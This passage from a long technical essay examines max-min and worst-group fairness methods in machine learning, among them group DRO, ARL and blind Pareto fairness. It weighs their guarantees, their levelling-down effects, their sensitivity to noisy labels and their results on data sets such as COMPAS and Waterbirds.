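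The starting figure of 0.3 is probably a misprint. The standard version of this data set scales crime rates from 0 to 1, so a model that always predicted 0.5 would have a squared error of at most 0.25. A fitted regression should not do worse than that for a whole group unless the group is tiny or very unusual. A starting error of 0.03 would fit the other numbers better. If that is the correct figure, max-min training reduced the largest error by about a third, rather than by the more than nine-tenths that 0.3 implies.

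The near-equality at the end is typical. If one group had a higher error than all the others, the program could usually lower that error by shifting a little weight toward the group, which would raise the others' errors. The shifting stops when at least one other group's error is equally high, or when the worst-off group's error cannot fall any further. Groups that are easier to predict can stay below the maximum.

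For the small data sets relevant to fairness, including COMPAS and Communities and Crime, Diana and colleagues tested the models on their training data. The results show that the algorithm can solve its optimisation problem, but not that its predictions would be as good for new defendants. Models trained for the worst-off group can perform much worse on new data than on their training data.

For two larger data sets, they held out 25% of the examples. On the bicycle data, with about 2,200 hours per season, errors on held-out data were almost identical to those in training. For detecting attacks among 50,790 internet connections, the largest group error was 0.0022 in training and 0.0029 on held-out data. The gap is small, but a different group had the largest error each time.

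### Levelling down

The bicycle result is a simple case of levelling down, because two seasons did worse and none did better. Martinez and colleagues, like Diana and colleagues, prove a guarantee against this. A max-min model is at least as good for every group as any equal-error model from the same set. The guarantee holds only if the program finds the true max-min solution. It applies to the errors the program minimised, so it may fail on new data, especially for small groups whose training error is a poor guide.

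With two groups, the Pareto optimal model with the smallest gap in loss also has the lowest worst-group loss. With three or more, the two criteria can conflict. A model can raise both the highest and the lowest error and still narrow the gap between them. The min-max ratio can also improve when both errors rise, as it did in the police face search.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes what levelling down could mean in medicine, using an imagined system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its operators first change some uncertain predictions for Black patients from low risk to high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. They stop when the false alarms become unacceptable, but the system still misses more cases among Black patients. They can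 close the remaining gap only by changing some white patients' predictions from high risk to low risk, so the system misses more cancers among white patients and finds no more among Black patients.

Nobody designing a screening program would choose to worsen results for the better-served group on its own merits. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that standard methods do this because they look for the most accurate model that satisfies equality. Changing a model's least confident predictions reduces accuracy only a little. Improving results slightly for one group and worsening them slightly for the other therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-served group all the way, which would mean overriding more confident predictions.

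Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each case, parity came from improving one group's results and worsening the other's. They acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the loss to one group might have been necessary for the other's gain. Reports on fairness methods usually give only the gap between groups, so a reader cannot tell who gained or lost. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group on average.

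Some philosophers defend levelling down. Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, so removing it makes a situation better in at least one respect even if nobody benefits. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can still reject levelling down overall. Equality might also bring indirect benefits, such as less stigma. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider these defences and conclude that they rarely succeed in machine learning, where practitioners seldom measure the benefits needed to justify the harm.

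Max-min fairness and parity do not always conflict. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) gives conditions under which a max-min solution must produce equal results, measured by the share of each group that the model correctly selects. The proof is by contradiction. If one group had a lower share than another, the model could be modified to raise the lowest share, so it would not have been max-min. When a model allocates a scarce resource, what one group gives up can go to another. But missing a cancer in one group doesn't help any other group, and the choice between the two rules matters most in cases like this.

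### A tiny gain at any price

The best-known objection to max-min reasoning comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that it gives absolute priority to the worst-off, however little they gain and however much everyone else loses. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. If treated, the first, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, and the second, who is dying of cancer, would live a few months longer. Harsanyi reads the difference principle as requiring the doctor to treat the second patient, because that patient is worse off.

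The same thing can happen with classifiers. In this invented example, groups A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of 10,000 people, and the entries are error rates.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 6% | 30.0% | 780 |
| Model 2 | 29% | 29% | 29.9% | 2,909 |

Max-min fairness selects Model 2, which prevents one error in group C and causes 2,130 in the other two groups. This one-error difference could be due to chance in the sample, so the rule might impose these losses on 9,000 people without improving predictions for group C.

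Rawls had anticipated the objection. He admitted that it seems extraordinary for the justice of a billion-dollar gain to the better-off to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He also gave a mathematical example for the maximin rule, under which a person facing uncertainty chooses the option with the best worst outcome. One option pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. A person following the rule always chooses the second, because 1/n is more than 0. If n is a million, that person gives up a chance of receiving a million to guarantee at least a millionth.

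Part of his answer was that such cases do not arise in the kind of society for which he designed the difference principle. He argued that in such a society, large gains to the better-off would come with gains to the worst-off, and competition and education would limit inequality.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness is separate from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. This answers some of Harsanyi's examples, such as the person who turns down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane might crash. That person is worried about an unlikely event, whereas the members of group C exist and the model fails for 30% of them.

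The antibiotic example is harder to dismiss. Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", not meant for doctors deciding how to treat patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept" and restated his examples on a larger scale. A government can face the same choice as the doctor when it divides a health budget between patients who would benefit most and those who are most hopelessly ill. Harsanyi asked what number of people could mark the point where one moral principle replaces another.

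Even if Rawls's reply succeeds in political philosophy, it does not protect max-min fairness in machine learning. Choosing a classifier for a court or a bank is much closer to the doctor's decision than to the design of a society, so it is one of the uses that Rawls disclaimed. There is also no reason to think that extreme trade-offs are impossible among classifiers. Diana and colleagues found a convex curve when they plotted overall error against the largest group error for the Communities data. On such a curve, each equal reduction in the largest group error raises overall error by at least as much as the one before, so the largest increases come just before the max-min solution.

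### Capping the largest error

The cap on group error, γ, that Diana and colleagues use to break ties also meets Harsanyi's objection if it is set slightly higher than the max-min solution requires. In the example above, a cap of 30% would allow Model 1, which would then be chosen because its total error is much lower.

Diana and colleagues train this version with a modified game in which the regulator's weights start at zero. After each round, a group's weight rises in proportion to how far its error exceeds γ, or falls if the error is below γ, but never drops below zero. The learner minimises the sum of the group errors, each multiplied by the group's share of the population plus its weight. A group whose error stays below γ therefore counts only in proportion to its size, as in average-loss training.

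The theoretical guarantee is much weaker here. The proof uses (1/(4ε²)) × (1/ε² + 2K)² rounds, which is about 250 billion for four groups and ε = 0.01. Nobody could fit that many models, so the evidence that the capped version works comes from experiments.

Those experiments show why a cap can be useful. On the COMPAS data, Diana and colleagues capped the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders the model predicted would reoffend. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Forcing the rate to zero in every group raised the overall error to 0.44, while capping it at 0.05 raised the error to only 0.39. The cap therefore led to 50 fewer errors per 1,000 people than a rate of zero. These figures also come from the training data.

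The cap also changes the moral rule, because once every group is under γ, the worst-off group has no further priority. Somebody has to decide what level is acceptable. This resembles sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly call for minimum acceptable rates for every group, such as a minimum share of cancers found. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds a baseline for each group to an egalitarian criterion, to rule out reaching equality by making better-off groups worse off.

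A cap on error rates doesn't remove the need for data. Ten people are far too few to tell whether a group's error rate is 28%, which meets a cap of 30%, or 32%, which exceeds it.

### Groups that are harder to predict

A newer objection is that max-min fairness compares groups only by their total loss. Martinez and colleagues show that, for two standard losses and with unlimited data, a group's total loss has two parts. One part is the lowest loss any model could achieve for that group, which depends on how predictable its outcomes are. The other is the extra loss from sharing a model with other groups.

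Suppose that always guessing the more common outcome gives an error of 0.40 in both group A and group B. The best possible model for A would reduce its error to 0.35, and the best for B would reduce its error to 0.10. If the program can reach 0.35 for A only by leaving B at 0.35, it will do so. A then gets all of its possible improvement, and B gets a sixth of its.

In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) instead propose dividing each group's reduction in loss from a simple baseline by the largest reduction possible for that group, then maximising the smallest of these fractions. They derive the rule from bargaining theory, treating the groups as parties who must agree on one model and the baseline as the outcome if they fail to agree.

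In their main example, Han and colleagues predict the incomes of white and nonwhite workers in North Dakota from age alone. They test minimax regret, which minimises the largest difference between a group's loss and the lowest loss it could have had, so the example is not direct evidence about max-min fairness. Minimax regret gave nonwhite workers 82% of their possible improvement over the baseline but gave white workers −74%, leaving them worse off than the baseline. Han and colleagues' rule gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

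Their argument is good when groups differ because of noise that no model could remove. It is less convincing when one group is harder to predict because the available features suit it poorly. In that case a high loss is still a disadvantage to the group, and dividing by a small possible improvement can make the model appear to serve the group adequately. The fraction also requires an estimate of the best possible model for each group, and a subgroup of ten people has too little data for that.

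### When the law asks for parity

Anti-discrimination law may prevent an organisation from choosing the max-min model, because the law often compares groups with one another rather than considering how well the worst-off group does. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) connects parity between groups to disparate impact, the US legal concept for practices that affect groups unequally whatever their intent. It also describes the 0.8 rule of thumb for the ratio between two groups' rates of favorable outcomes. For criminal justice, the paper proposes minimising a weighted total of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other, such as five percentage points.

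The max-min model's group errors on COMPAS were within about three points of one another, so it would satisfy a five-point tolerance on overall error. These errors don't show whether it would satisfy the same tolerance on false negatives or whether it predicts reoffending at similar rates for each race. Two groups can have the same overall error even if most mistakes are false positives in one and false negatives in the other.

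If a court or regulator requires equal errors, an organisation can still start from the max-min model and worsen it until the errors match. Martinez and colleagues show that no group then ends up worse off than under a model trained directly for equal errors. Before deciding whether to require equal errors, policymakers can also use this procedure to see how many extra errors each group would suffer.

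## Text autocomplete: protecting groups nobody has labelled

Diana and colleagues' regulator has to measure each group's loss, so it needs a group label for every training example. Many systems don't have these labels. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word does not record its user's race or dialect, and Lahoti and colleagues point out that US rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race, sex or religion. Hashimoto and colleagues developed a form of max-min training that works without group labels. The only information it needs about the groups is the smallest share (α), a lower limit on the fraction of the population in the smallest protected group.

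### How a badly served group shrinks

People who get poor suggestions may stop using a keyboard. The next version then trains on less of their writing and serves the remaining users even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification. In their model, the number of users in group k after each round is

λ_k × ν(R_k) + b_k

where λ_k is the current number of users, R_k is the group's average loss, ν(R_k) is the share of users who stay at that loss, and b_k is the number of newcomers. If the loss stays constant, the group settles at b_k/(1 − ν) users. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every round, and the share who leave equals the error rate. A group with a 5% error rate settles at 20,000 users and a group with a 50% error rate at 2,000, although the same number of people tried the system.

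The groups can start out equal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a model outputs a single number for two groups, one at −1 and the other at +1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from that number. Minimizing the average loss gives the mean, which is 0 when the groups are the same size. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the mean moves toward it, so more of its users stay and more of the other group's users leave. With a retention rate of e^(−loss), a small imbalance grows by about 10% per round.

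They also simulated a classifier for two groups that start at the same size. One boundary works well for both, but the best straight-line boundary for either group is no better than guessing for the other. Under average-loss training, whichever group fell behind rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds in most runs. Their method kept accuracy at about 80%. In a separate test with unbalanced groups, it achieved 75% accuracy for a minority that made up 1% of the data.

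### A worst case without labels

The method is a version of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model against the worst of a set of reweighted versions of the data. Let P be the original distribution and Q a reweighted one. Hashimoto and colleagues measure the distance between them with the chi-squared divergence:

D(Q‖P) = ∫ (dQ/dP − 1)² dP

In a data set, dQ/dP is a weight on each example. The weights average 1, and the divergence is the average squared difference between a weight and 1. The chi-squared ball of radius r contains every reweighting whose divergence is at most r. Training minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting in the ball can produce.

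To protect an unlabelled group, the ball must be large enough to include the reweighting that leaves only that group. If the group makes up at least a share α of the population, this reweighting gives nobody a weight above 1/α. For α up to one half, no squared difference can then exceed

r = (1/α − 1)²

so a ball of this radius contains every group of size α or more. Whatever the groups turn out to be, none can have a higher average loss than the worst case in the ball. For α = 0.2, the largest weight is 5 and r is 16.

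The program does not have to search through the reweightings. Hashimoto and colleagues instead minimise a "dual" form of the worst-case loss, which uses a single threshold, η:

min_η { C × √(E[(ℓ − η)₊²]) + η }, with C = √(2r + 1)

Here ℓ is the loss on an example, and (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which ℓ exceeds the threshold η, or zero if it does not. Examples with losses below η have no influence on the model. An excess of 2 counts four times as much as an excess of 1.

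This procedure minimises an upper limit on the worst group's loss, and that limit may be far above the actual loss. Hashimoto and colleagues expect the limit to be tight when everyone in a group has about the same loss. It is loose when a well-served group contains a few people with very high losses, and the procedure may then reduce those people's losses instead of the worst-off group's.

They also prove that the method can keep every group's share above α over time if each group makes up more than a share α of newcomers and the worst-case loss stays low enough in every round. They admit that the loss condition is hard to verify in practice.

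### A thousand people retyping tweets

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets. Earlier researchers had estimated which tweets were in African-American English and which were in Standard American English. African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets in each of five mixtures. Hashimoto's team trained two systems on each mixture, one with average loss and one with DRO. All ten were simple models that predict a word from the one before it.

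Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each used one of the systems to retype ten tweets on an on-screen keyboard. Fifty people tried each system with each dialect, for a total of 1,000 people. They rated their happiness with the task from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing.

Because running the systems for many rounds with real users would have cost too much, Hashimoto and colleagues used the survey answers to estimate satisfaction and retention for other mixtures, then simulated the long-run dynamics. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but slightly lowered the majority's figures. If those retention rates held, the minority would settle at twice as many users, b/0.15 instead of b/0.3, because the share leaving each round would halve.

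The answers are good evidence that DRO improved suggestions for tweets in African-American English, but weaker evidence about the people who speak it, because the study assigned workers to a dialect's tweets and did not recruit speakers of that dialect. Nobody left a service, and a rating of a paid typing task may reflect more than the quality of its suggestions. The study also had only two groups, each making up at least 10% of the training data.

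### What more attributes do to the multiplier

Subgroups are often much smaller than 10%. With five evenly split binary attributes, α is 1/32, and with ten it is 1/1,024. The radius grows roughly with the square of 1/α, and the multiplier C grows with 1/α.

| Smallest share (α) | Radius (r) | Multiplier (C) | Smallest group in 10,000 people | Fewest people who can carry all the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
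| 0.2 | 16 | 5.7 | 2,000 | about 303 |
| 1/32 | 961 | 44 | about 312 | about 5 |
| 1/1,024 | 1,046,529 | 1,447 | about 10 | 1 |

The last column follows from the dual form. At the best threshold, the share of examples with losses above η is at least 1/C², and it can fall to about that level when those losses are similar. Training with this multiplier to protect a group of 312 people can therefore put all the weight on about five people. With ten attributes, it can put all the weight on one person, in which case the program minimises the largest loss in the data set.

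Part of this is avoidable. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller multiplier, √(1 + r), which is about 4.1, 31 and 1,023 for the three rows. It matches the ball exactly, whereas the larger multiplier in effect doubles the radius. With the smaller one, the fewest people who can carry all the weight in the second row rises from about five to about ten. The radius is also larger than necessary. If weights average 1 and none exceeds 1/α, their average square cannot exceed 1/α, so a radius of 1/α − 1 would include every protected group. Together, these changes reduce the multiplier to √(1/α), or about 2.2, 5.7 and 32. The fewest people who can carry all the weight then matches the size of the smallest group.

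But with ten attributes, that is still only ten people in 10,000, and the program has to choose them by their losses. If 1% of the labels are wrong, 100 people are mislabelled, and a model that predicts well will have high losses on most of them because its correct predictions won't match their labels. These people could easily fill the top ten places, leaving no weight for a real subgroup of ten, and fitting the model to their wrong labels would make it worse.

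### When the highest losses are mistakes

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that noisy examples can look like a minority group. They also called their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

Zhai and colleagues tested the problem on 5,049 training records from COMPAS, the reoffending data. They compared average-loss training with chi-squared DRO and with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which minimises the average loss over the worst-predicted share α of records. Both robust methods were less accurate than average-loss training, overall and for the worst of four overlapping race and sex groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 records with the highest losses, retrained the model, and repeated this until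 they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, both robust methods became accurate and stable.

This alone doesn't prove that the removed records were errors. Some may have belonged to people whose behavior was hard to predict, the very people a max-min method should consider. In a more convincing test, Zhai and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. Average-loss training got only slightly worse, while both robust methods again became much less accurate and less stable.

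Their remedy, DORO, discards a chosen share ε of each training batch, the examples with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) later compared the two methods on COMPAS and reported a worst-group accuracy of 52% for DORO and 48% for ordinary DRO. DORO can still miss a subgroup smaller than ε if the model serves nearly all its members badly. With ε set to 1%, for example, it could discard every member of a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of the examples.

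*Contextures* (2025) doubts that the many newer versions of DRO generalise any better to changed populations.

### Looking for regions of error

Lahoti and colleagues try to distinguish minorities from noise by where they fall in the data. Random labelling errors should be scattered, whereas members of a badly served group may share features, such as similar jobs or postcodes. In adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), a second model, the adversary, assigns each person a weight based on their features and label. The adversary learns to give high weights where the main model's losses are high, and the main model learns to reduce the weighted loss.

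The adversary is deliberately simple. In the main experiments it was linear, so it could raise the weights of a broad region but not of scattered individuals. Every example kept some weight, whereas DRO gives none to examples whose loss is below the threshold.

Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from the training data and used them only to measure the results. The table gives the AUC of the worst-off group, averaged over ten runs. The DRO results are from the version they tuned for overall AUC, which did better than the one tuned by Hashimoto and colleagues' procedure.

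| Lowest group AUC | Average-loss training | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL beat DRO on all three data sets. On the income and law school data, it did slightly better than average-loss training and also beat a standard method that uses group labels to give smaller groups more weight. On COMPAS, ARL did slightly worse than average-loss training, and worse than the group-label method, which had a lowest AUC of 0.679.

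Lahoti and colleagues suspect that COMPAS has noisy labels and that its features reveal too little about group membership. A linear model could predict race from the other features and the label with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on the income data and 94% on the law school data. But about 86% of people in the income data are white, so predicting "white" for everyone would be nearly as accurate as the linear model on that dataset.

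In a test on the income data with α set to 0.2, ARL and DRO performed almost equally well for women until more than 20% of the labels were reversed. Above that level, DRO got much worse. ARL was also sensitive to wrong labels, because it cannot distinguish them from true labels that the model predicts badly.

ARL misses any subgroup that the features and labels do not reveal, and Lahoti and colleagues do not claim that it helps such groups. A linear adversary has particular trouble with small intersections. It can add a weight for features common among women to a weight for features common among Black people, but it cannot represent a disadvantage that appears only when the two occur together. A more flexible adversary could represent that disadvantage, but it would also be better at singling out noise.

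### A guarantee that ends in a coin toss

In *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021) ask how small the protected groups can be if a program must protect every possible group of a given size. They prove that the worst-group loss doesn't depend on the number of groups. It is the same as with only two groups, the worst-predicted share α of people and everyone else.

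The blind Pareto fairness method alternates between training a model and raising the weights of examples with high losses. The weights have a fixed average and a small minimum, so even people the model serves well have some influence on training. The minimum is meant to prevent unnecessary harm to the rest of the population, which DRO can cause by ignoring everyone whose loss is below its threshold.

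Below a critical group size, however, the best solution is to predict every outcome with equal probability for everyone. With two possible outcomes, the critical size is

2 × E[min_y p(y | X)]

where p(y | X) is the probability of outcome y for someone with features X. This is twice the error rate of the best possible classifier. To see why, imagine 100 people with identical features, 85 of whom earn at most $50,000 and 15 of whom earn more. The best prediction is wrong for 15 of them. Now form a group from those 15 and 15 of the others. In this group of 30, the features give no information about income, so a model cannot reliably do better than 50–50. Someone who must protect every group of 30 must protect this one too.

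Martinez and colleagues found a critical size of about 30% on the income data. Two evenly split binary attributes produce subgroups of 25%, which is already below it. They trained blind Pareto fairness for several values of α and measured accuracy for each racial group on held-out data:

| Smallest share (α) | White | Black | Asian or Pacific Islander | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 80.2% | 88.0% | 79.1% | 86.9% |
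| 35% | 65.0% | 69.7% | 64.1% | 68.5% |
| 15% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 51.0% | 53.5% |

Protecting smaller groups made predictions worse for every racial group. This is levelling down again, although the method does not protect these racial groups specifically. At α = 15%, Black people made up 5.6% of the group the method identified as worst off but 9.6% of the population. People earning over $50,000 made up about 51% of that group but 24% of the population. The method had mostly found people whose incomes were hard to predict, and that group was slightly whiter than the population.

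Blind Pareto fairness gives no guarantee to a subgroup smaller than the minimum size α, and lowering α far enough to include that subgroup can make the predictions useless for everyone. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) also tended toward predictions no better than a coin toss when its adversary was flexible.

### Choosing examples by their gradients

Li and colleagues aim to minimise the average loss of the worst-predicted share α, a goal they call "α-sized worst-case fairness". They argue that a high loss is a poor reason to give an example more weight. Their method instead uses gradients, which describe how the model would change if it trained on an example. It compares each example's gradient with the average gradient of the worst-predicted share. If the two point in similar directions, training on the example should help the worst-predicted people, so the method gives the example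 a positive weight. It gives all other examples zero weight.

They tested the method on four subgroups formed from two attributes. The attributes were sex and race for the first three data sets, and sex and age for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Each figure is the test accuracy for the worst-off subgroup, averaged over ten runs. The last row gives results for Minimax Pareto Fairness, a 2020 method that uses group labels.

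| Lowest subgroup accuracy | Income (α = 4.8%) | Law school (α = 2.7%) | COMPAS (α = 9.5%) | CelebA (α = 7.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 69.7% | 56.1% | 47.7% | 45.9% |
| CVaR | 69.9% | 57.1% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| Blind Pareto fairness | 76.9% | 75.9% | 56.4% | 90.3% |
| Gradient weighting | 79.8% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 91.1% |
| Group labels known | 81.2% | 78.7% | 63.9% | 91.6% |

Gradient weighting nearly matches the method that is given the groups. But the comparison leaves out average-loss training, so it does not show how much any of these methods improved on an ordinary model. The income results also look much worse by F1-score. The worst-off subgroup scored 0.50 with gradient weighting and 0.16 with DRO.

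Blind Pareto fairness does surprisingly well here, given that Martinez and colleagues found near-random predictions on the income data at α = 15%. Different ways of measuring accuracy probably explain part of the difference. Martinez and colleagues drew each prediction at random using the model's probabilities, so a model that gave the right answer a 52% probability was right 52% of the time. Li and colleagues count a prediction as correct whenever the right answer has a probability above 50%, so a model can score well even when its probabilities are close to 50%.

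The method needs a value for α, and Li and colleagues suggest estimating it without recording anyone's true group. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, a second toss determines the answer. If a share β of people report belonging to the group, the group's estimated share of the population is 2β − 1/2. This protects privacy but is too imprecise for small subgroups. With 10,000 people, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, roughly nine times the size of a subgroup that makes up 1/1,024 of the population.

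Small subgroups are also a problem in training. One version of the method looks for the worst-predicted examples within batches of 128. It selects three examples per batch at α = 2.7% and none at α = 1/1,024. Another version searches the whole data set, which avoids this problem, but small subgroups still contain too few people. In either version, a subgroup gets no weight if its members' gradients point away from those of the other badly predicted people, so the rule that filters out noise can also filter out a small subgroup with unusual needs.

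### Flagging minorities and mislabelling them

The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes worst-case training as especially helpful for intersecting groups. Two 2026 papers show more clearly how hard it is to tell such groups from noise.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) identifies likely minority examples by how strongly a trained model reacts to small disturbances. It was tested on 4,795 photographs of birds, in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. The minorities are 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. Without group labels, the method flagged about 70% of each minority, so the smaller group was no harder to find. But 293 of its 462 flags were on majority images. Rebalancing the data with these flags gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true group labels.

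Wrong labels may also be concentrated in the groups that need protection. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test that makes up to 60% of the labels in minority subgroups wrong and leaves all other labels unchanged. Earlier tests, including those by Lahoti and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues, reversed labels at random across the data set. Concentrated errors are harder for ARL's approach because they form a region of high loss that looks just like a badly served group. If there are only two possible labels and 60% of a subgroup's are wrong, a model that fits that subgroup's training data perfectly will be wrong about most of the subgroup's members.

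## Photographs and hospital records: does the gain hold on new data?

Even when every label is correct, a model can fit a group's training examples perfectly and still make many mistakes on new members of the group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* when they trained large neural networks with group DRO, a form of max-min training for known groups. Like the learner-regulator game, group DRO raises the weight of any group with a high loss. It updates both the group weights and the network after each small batch of examples, and it produces one network instead of a random mixture.

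### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues made the 4,795 bird photographs described above, called Waterbirds, by cutting water birds and land birds out of their original photographs and pasting 95% of each kind onto its usual background. A network can therefore label most of the birds correctly by looking only at the background. Their second data set, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. The third, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the network decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions.

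Each group combines a correct answer with a background, a sex, or the presence or absence of a negative word. The smallest groups are 56 water birds on land, 1,387 blond men, and 1,521 sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negative word.

Sex is the only protected attribute in the three data sets, so none of these groups is an intersection of several protected attributes. A group such as blond men combines sex with the label that the network has to predict. Accuracy for blond men is the share of them that the network recognises as blond. The worst-group accuracy on CelebA is therefore the lowest of four rates, the true positive and true negative rates for each sex.

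| Worst-group accuracy | Average loss, training data | Average loss, new data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard settings | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Birds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard settings | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
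| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard settings | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO did no better than average-loss training on CelebA and less than a point better on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it offered no improvement with these settings, although their figures show a 17-point gain on Waterbirds.

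### When every training loss is zero

A flexible network can get every training example right with near certainty. Every group's loss is then almost zero, including the largest, so changing the group weights has almost no effect. Training on the average loss gives the same result. Both objectives are then close to zero whether the network has learned what water birds look like or has memorised 56 photographs.

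Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reproduced the second kind of network with simulated data in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Each example had one reliable feature, one misleading feature that was usually right, and 1,200 random features. A model trained to minimise average loss used the misleading feature for most examples and memorised the exceptions by their random features. New exceptions had different random features, so the model got them wrong.

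The remedy in the table is regularisation, which means preventing a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues either raised the usual penalty on large network parameters by a factor of 1,000 or more, or stopped training early, after a single pass through the photographs.

When the network cannot fit the training data perfectly, the training method determines which groups have the errors. Training on average loss leaves them in the small groups, so regularisation alone made the worst group's results worse. On the bird photographs, that group's accuracy on new data dropped from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty. Group DRO keeps accuracy high in every group, and most of that accuracy carries over to new examples because the network can no longer memorise the training data. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by at most three points.

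With the strong penalty, accuracy on the birds still fell by 15.4 points from training to new data for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. At C = 2, the best value for the birds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 water birds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 land birds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The adjustment accounts for overfitting in small groups but doesn't provide more examples of them.

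In a supplementary test closer to the problem of many attributes, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex in CelebA with wearing lipstick and added eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with hair color, these made 64 groups. The lowest accuracy among the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used those four groups and 37.8% for average-loss training. Irrelevant attributes therefore reduced the gain without removing it. But the 64 groups still averaged about 2,500 photographs each, and the test measured accuracy only for the original four, so low accuracy in one of the 64 could have gone undetected.

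### Rebalancing the groups

Simpler methods, such as drawing training examples equally often from every group, achieve much of the same gain. After tuning each method, Sagawa and colleagues reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on the birds and 83.3% on CelebA with equal sampling, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, slightly below average-loss training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

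The CelebA comparison is less certain than the size of the data set suggests. The standard error for group DRO is 2.3 points, which implies that the worst group has fewer than 200 people in the test set.

Idrissi and colleagues compared equal sampling, group DRO and an even simpler method, which randomly discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. They also used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. Each comment is labelled with the identities it mentions.

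| Worst-group accuracy on new data | Average loss | Equal sampling | Discarding examples | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Birds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |

The three methods that use group labels differed by a statistically significant amount only on MultiNLI. Average-loss training also did much better here than in the earlier experiments, reaching 85.5% on the birds compared with 63.7% for Sagawa and colleagues' tuned version. Part of group DRO's original advantage may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

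For the birds, discarding examples leaves four groups of 56, or 224 photographs out of 4,795. A network does better for its worst group even with 95% of the data removed. Most of the discarded photographs only reinforced the link between birds and backgrounds, and the networks had already learned from a large collection of other images.

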